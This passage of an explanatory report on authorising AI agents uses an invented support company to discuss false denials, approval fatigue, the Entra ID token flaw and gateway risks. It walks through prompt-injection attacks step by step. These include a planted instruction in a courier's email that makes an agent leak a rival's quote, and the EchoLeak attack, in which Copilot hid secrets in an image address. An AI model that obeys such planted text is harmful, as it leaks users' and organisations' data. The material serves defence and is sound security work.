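If the system takes the price of the kettle as the limit, it will deny a legitimate refund of £44 that includes postage. Progent would return the reason to the agent, which could then refund £40 and refer the postage to staff. An agent that received a refusal without a reason might keep trying, or tell the customer that no refund was possible.

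False denials can outnumber attacks. Suppose the company handles 2,000 requests a week, 10 of which contain a planted instruction. If those attacks succeeded as often as the ones on GPT-4o, about four would work without a defence and 0.1 with Progent. If the defence also wrongly denied 2 per cent of the other 1,990 requests, staff would have about 40 false denials a week to sort out. At ten minutes each, that is nearly seven hours of work to prevent four attacks. The work would be worthwhile if each attack exposed customers' records, but not if it only led to a wrongly paid £40 refund.

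Staff could check a sample of the requests that the derived rules would have denied, using the same kind of trial as for the company's fixed rules. They should count refusals, questions to customers and drafts waiting for review separately, because wrongly refusing a customer does much more harm than asking one question. The company could then keep strict derived limits on access to customer records, and let small refunds go through under its fixed rules even when the request is vague.

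## Attacks made of permitted requests, and the authorisation service as a target

Several requests can do harm together even if each is within its limits. Suppose a manager at the support company asks an office agent to compare quotes from two couriers, then email one of them, Swift, about Monday's collection. The rules for this task let the agent read both quotes and write to Swift. But Swift's last email contains a planted instruction to mention the rival's price in any reply. The agent follows it and leaks the rival's quote by reading a file the manager told it to read and emailing a recipient the manager named.

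A decision point that checks only the current request can't prevent this, because the manager asked the agent to email Swift. The decision point must also check what the agent has already read and whether any of it is in the message. Surapani and colleagues call such checks path-aware. The company's refund rule already includes one such check, on whether the model has read outside text.

### EchoLeak

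In 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed how permitted actions could leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, now listed as CVE-2025-32711.

1. An outsider emails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the employee, under headings on topics that staff often ask about.
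2. The employee later asks Copilot about one of these topics. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information it has into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. The address belongs to a Microsoft Teams service on the list of approved image sources, and that service passes the request, with the secret in it, to the attacker's server.

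The attack combined three permissions, each with an ordinary purpose: to read outsiders' mail, to read the company's data and to load images from approved addresses. The employee didn't need to click on anything. The image was an exit point, and Copilot made no request to send a message, so a rule about sending email would not have applied.

Microsoft's filter for planted instructions also missed the email, and its filter for outside links missed links written in a less common way. EchoLeak was therefore partly an ordinary software flaw. But repairing the link filter blocks only one route out for the data, and Willison (2025) expects the same kind of theft wherever a system combines private data, malicious text and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta".

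Aim reported the attack in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft published its advisory in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. The fix required no action from customers. Ravia claims that customers couldn't have prevented the attack through their own settings, though his firm sells protection against such attacks.

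### Facts that no single request reveals

An agent can also work out confidential information by combining answers that are harmless separately. Suppose the support company lets an analysis agent see refund totals for groups of customers, but not for individuals. One query gives £900 for the 20 customers on a street, and another gives £860 for 19 of them. The remaining customer must have received £40.

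Database designers have long known about this problem, and they can defend against it by auditing queries or adding random noise to the answers. Surapani and colleagues point out that these defences don't transfer directly to agents, which combine changing material from many sources in ordinary language. For example, a personal assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts might infer a relationship that none of these sources discloses.

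Their review sets out seven requirements for agent authorisation and rates ten families of mechanisms against each. One requirement is aggregation bounds, which are limits on the total an agent may learn or disclose during a task. Eight families do not address it at all. The other two, which track the flow of information and record the history of actions, meet it only partially. It is the only requirement that no family meets more than partially. According to the review, MCP with OAuth and Amazon's Bedrock Agents also lack such limits.

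Two team members assigned the ratings based on 89 sources, so the result shows a gap in that literature but doesn't prove that nobody has built such a limit. Limits on some totals are easy to enforce. For example, a payments service can add up an agent's refunds for the day, but calculating how much an agent has learned about a customer is much harder.

### The price of limiting combinations

One answer is to track where data came from, as CaMeL does. The program around the model could label the rival's quote "staff only" and refuse to put it in an email to Swift. But anything the model writes after reading the quote may contain some of it. Labelling everything the model writes from then on would block the harmless question about Monday, while labelling only exact copies would miss a sentence telling Swift that its rival is 10 per cent cheaper. Surapani and colleagues list tracking data through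 summaries and memory as an unsolved problem.

They also suggest that an agent that has read untrusted text should need fresh authorisation before it writes anything. This would have stopped the email to Swift, but an agent that answers customers' letters would need authorisation for nearly every reply.

Limits on how much an agent can do in a given period cost less to run. The company could allow each agent to read 50 customer records an hour. A hijacked agent would then need 100 hours to copy 5,000 records, which gives staff time to notice. An attacker who controlled all three agents could read 150 an hour unless the agents shared one limit, which would require a central counter. On the busiest day of the year, the limit might also stop agents from serving real customers. It would not stop an attack like EchoLeak, which can steal a valuable secret in a single answer.

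An owner can instead ban certain combinations of permissions. Copilot would be much less useful if it couldn't read both outside mail and internal files, but it could manage without loading images from addresses the model writes. The accounts agent is a harder case because it has to read customers' emails, look up their records and reply. The company could let it read only the record of the customer it is dealing with and reply only to that customer's registered address. The agent would keep all three permissions, but a planted instruction could then send a customer's data only to that customer, provided the agent couldn't first change the registered address.

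### Permissions spread across several agents

Banning a combination of permissions in any one agent doesn't help if two agents hold the combination between them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such cases before the agents start work. The owner draws a graph of which agents can influence which others. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The graph includes only links between agents in distant parts of the organisation.

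To measure the distance between two resources, Parisel arranges the organisation as a tree. If *D* is the number of levels from the top down to the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, the distance is

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

In Parisel's invented example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top. With *F* at 1.75, a finance resource and an engineering resource are 1.75/8, or about 0.22, apart. Resources that have only the whole organisation in common are 1.75/2, or about 0.88, apart. The owner chooses the distance at which a link counts.

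The owner then looks for three patterns in the graph.

- An agent that can approve access can influence the agent that would use it.
- An agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it.
- An agent can influence another, and between them they reach areas that the owner wants to keep separate.

Suppose the support company lets the refunds agent pay more than £100 only after the accounts agent has confirmed the customer's identity. The refunds agent can write to the customer notes, and the accounts agent reads them. An attacker who hijacks the refunds agent could write "identity confirmed by phone" in the notes and get the accounts agent's confirmation. A review of each agent's permissions would probably miss this, because each agent has a good reason for its access to the notes.

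The search takes little computation, because twenty agents with 50 permitted actions each give at most 950,000 pairs of actions to compare. But Parisel reports no measurements from a real organisation. A path in the graph also doesn't show that an attack along it would work, so the method will probably raise many false alarms.

The distance measure could also miss real problems. In the example, two agents that share a queue within one finance unit have a distance of 0.014 in one direction, far below the threshold of 0.22, so the graph omits that link. The support company's agents all work in one small department, so the same threshold could hide the route through the customer notes. The company would need a much lower threshold, which would produce more false alarms.

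### Approval fatigue

Human approval can catch combinations that nobody thought to ban, but only if the reviewer reads the request. Too many requests make staff approve mechanically, and Surapani and colleagues warn that they can also lead to broad "remember my approval" settings, which bring back standing access. They recommend showing the reviewer the action, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. A manager who saw "contains data from the rival's quote" on the approval request for the email to Swift would have a good chance of stopping it.

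It is less clear how quickly reviewers' attention declines. The 93 per cent approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite doesn't show how the share of harmful requests that reviewers approve changes as the number of requests rises. Surapani and colleagues regard the right number of prompts as an open research question.

The share of harmful requests that approval stops is the share that reaches a reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. Suppose the company asks for approval only when an email contains private data. This covers 80 per cent of harmful requests, and staff who see few requests catch 95 per cent of those, so they stop 76 per cent. If the company asks for approval of everything, every harmful request reaches a reviewer, but tired staff might catch only 60 per cent. With these invented figures, the company stops more attacks by asking for approval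 less often.

The company could measure its own catch rate by mixing harmless test requests, made to look like attacks, into the queue. If staff approve 8 out of 20, they are catching about 60 per cent. A test this small gives only a rough figure, but it would show whether the approval step is catching attacks at all.

### The Entra ID flaw

All these measures rely on the system that establishes who is making a request. Many organisations use Microsoft's Entra ID, which checks logins and issues tokens for Microsoft 365, the Azure cloud and other applications. Each organisation has a tenant, its own directory of users, devices and settings. In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that would have let him act as any user in almost any tenant.

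Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, traces the flaw to two faults. The first was in the undocumented "Actor tokens" that Microsoft's own services used to act for users when they contacted each other. Each token worked for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. A service such as Exchange, which handles email, put the token inside an unsigned statement naming the user, so whoever held the token could name anyone. The second fault was in the Azure AD Graph API, an older interface for managing tenants, which accepted Actor tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from.

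An attack would have gone as follows.

1. The attacker gets an Actor token in a tenant they control.
2. The attacker puts it in a statement that names a user in the victim's tenant. Tenant identifiers are public, and Microsoft numbered users in sequence, so guessing a valid user number would take minutes to hours.
3. The interface accepts the statement, and the attacker looks up the tenant's administrators.
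4. The attacker names one of those administrators in a new statement and can then create accounts, change settings or grant access to email and files.

The victim's tenant had no record of the attacker reading its directory. Changes usually appeared in its audit log, but under the name of the impersonated administrator. Mollema tested the steps only in his own tenants. He reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft released a worldwide fix three days later. In August, Microsoft also blocked the method he had used to obtain Actor tokens for this interface.

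Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers can search their own audit logs with a query that Mollema published. The query finds changes logged under a user's login name but with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, a mismatch that Actor tokens leave behind. It can't detect an attacker who only read the directory. The Cloud Security Alliance lists two published severity scores for the flaw, 9.0 and 10.0 out of 10.

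### Why a check on each request did not help

The interface checked every request. It received a token with a genuine signature and a statement naming an administrator, and administrators may do almost anything. It was right to allow the request for the administrator named, but the request came from an attacker. Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* therefore classifies the flaw as improper authentication.

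Stricter rules in the victim's tenant wouldn't have helped, because Actor tokens completely bypassed Conditional Access, the Entra ID feature that lets an organisation require, for example, an approved device.

If the support company had used Entra ID to identify the staff who may change its refund rules, an attacker who exploited this flaw could have created an administrator's account, logged in with it and raised the refund limit. The gateway would then have checked every refund against the attacker's limit. To prevent this, the company needs at least one check that doesn't depend on Entra ID. It could require two members of staff to sign each rule change with hardware keys, and register those keys in a separate system that no Entra ID administrator can change.

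### Gateways that hold many keys

A gateway that stores the keys to several services concentrates authority, as an identity service does. On the support host, the gateway holds the payments token so that the agents don't have to. If it also held the database, email and courier tokens, an attacker who hijacked one agent would find no tokens to steal, but an attacker who took over the gateway would have all four and could use them without consulting the decision point. The LiteLLM compromise showed this danger, since a model proxy holds a key for every supplier it connects to.

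The company could run a separate gateway for each service, under separate accounts and preferably on separate machines. An attacker who took over the email gateway could then send emails but not pay refunds. The company would have four gateways to update instead of one, and if they all ran the same software, one flaw might let an attacker into all of them.

A gateway can also avoid storing permanent keys by requesting, for each call, a token that expires within minutes. An attacker who controls the gateway could still request tokens, but once staff shut the attacker out, any copied tokens would soon stop working. The service that issues the tokens then becomes a more valuable target than the gateway.

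### Does zero trust only move the attack surface?

Zero trust therefore moves some of the attack surface from the agents to the service that authorises them. The decision point, the identity service and the gateway are privileged interfaces that a simpler system might not have. But moving risk is worthwhile if the new location is easier to defend or if less can go wrong there.

Suppose the company has *n* standing credentials. An attacker has a yearly chance *p* of stealing each one, which would cost the company *l*. With a decision service and task-limited tokens, the cost of each theft falls to *l′*, but there is a yearly chance *q* that an attacker takes over the service and causes harm *H*. The service reduces expected losses if

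$$n\,p\,(l-l') > q\,H$$

If taking over the service exposes exactly what all the old credentials exposed together, then *H* = *nl*, and the condition becomes

$$q < p\left(1-\frac{l'}{l}\right)$$

The number of credentials no longer affects the comparison, which now depends on whether the service is harder to compromise than a typical credential was. The next table uses invented figures for 30 credentials, with *p* at 2 per cent, *l* at £10,000 and *l′* at £500.

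| Arrangement | Loss from stolen credentials | Loss from the service | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing credentials only | £6,000 | None | £6,000 |
| Well-protected service, *q* = 0.5% | £300 | £1,500 | £1,800 |
| Poorly protected service, *q* = 5% | £300 | £15,000 | £15,300 |
| Well-protected service, old credentials still valid | £6,000 | £1,500 | £7,500 |

The exchange is worthwhile here if *q* is below 1.9 per cent. The mistake in the last row is probably common. A company that installs a decision service but leaves the old credentials active adds to its attack surface without removing any of it.

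Reducing *H* makes the exchange much safer. Suppose the payments service caps refunds at £1,000 a day, whatever token it receives, and the customer database has a similar cap on records. If these caps reduced *H* from £300,000 to £60,000, the authorisation service would be worth having even if *q* were 9 per cent.

Expected losses leave out the worst case, in which everything fails on the same day. An attacker is unlikely to steal all 30 scattered credentials at once, but one who takes over the service gains equivalent access. A company that couldn't survive a £300,000 loss might reasonably reject the service, or insist on the caps first, even if the service would lower its average loss.

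The Entra ID case is evidence both for and against centralising authorisation. A flaw in the service exposed almost every tenant, but a single fix protected them all within three days. After the Drift theft, by contrast, customers had to find and cancel many of their API keys one at a time.

Anderson also required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse thoroughly, and Entra ID is much too large for that. Its flaw involved undocumented tokens and an old interface that Microsoft had already replaced. Practical 365 notes that the flaw went undetected throughout Microsoft's company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. A service that compares a few stored values against a short list of rules is much easier to audit. The support company can keep its decision point that small, but it will probably still buy its identity service from a large supplier.

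### Separate keys and several issuers

Microsoft's national clouds, which it runs separately from its public cloud, use their own signing keys. Mollema thinks the separate keys would probably have stopped an attack from the public cloud, though he couldn't test it. The support company could likewise sign refund tokens with one key and customer-record tokens with another. The payments service would accept only tokens signed with the refund key, so an attacker who stole the other key couldn't use it to pay refunds.

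Replacing one key with two, each protecting half of the resources and as likely to be stolen as the original, halves the damage from one theft but leaves the expected loss unchanged. An attacker who takes over an administrator account that can use both keys still gets access to all the resources.

Requiring approval from two separate issuers for a sensitive action can reduce the risk further. If an attacker has a 1 per cent yearly chance of compromising each issuer and the two are independent, the chance of compromising both in the same year is 0.01 per cent. However, this makes the system less reliable, because the action can't proceed unless both issuers are available. If each is available 99.9 per cent of the time, both are available only about 99.8 per cent of the time.

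If a service accepts a token from any one of several issuers, an attacker needs to compromise only the weakest. Each service should therefore list which users and agents each issuer may vouch for. The Azure AD Graph API failed at a similar check when it accepted a token from one tenant as authentication for a user in another. Surapani and colleagues observe that there is still no settled way for a service to judge a claim from another organisation's issuer if it has never dealt with that issuer.

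### Overload and independent logs

An attacker who can't take over the decision service may try to overload it. Surapani and colleagues describe an attack in which a manipulated agent sends many borderline requests, each of which needs a slow, detailed check. If the gateway denies requests whenever the service fails to respond, the attacker gets nothing through but can still block everyone's refunds. A limit on each agent's requests would stop one hijacked agent from using up all the capacity.

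The company also needs logs that the authorisation service can't alter. Entra ID kept no log when it issued an Actor token, so nobody could compare the tokens in use with those it had issued. Vodafone had the same problem with its wiretaps. On the support host, the website can record tasks on one machine, the payments service can record refunds on another, and a program can compare the two each morning. A refund without a matching task means someone has bypassed or misused the authorisation system, even if the token was genuine.

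The comparison detects the theft only after the money has gone, and an attacker who can write to both machines can defeat it. The comparison also requires each record to identify the task and the person behind it, which many organisations can't yet do. In a 2026 survey cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28 per cent of respondents said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.
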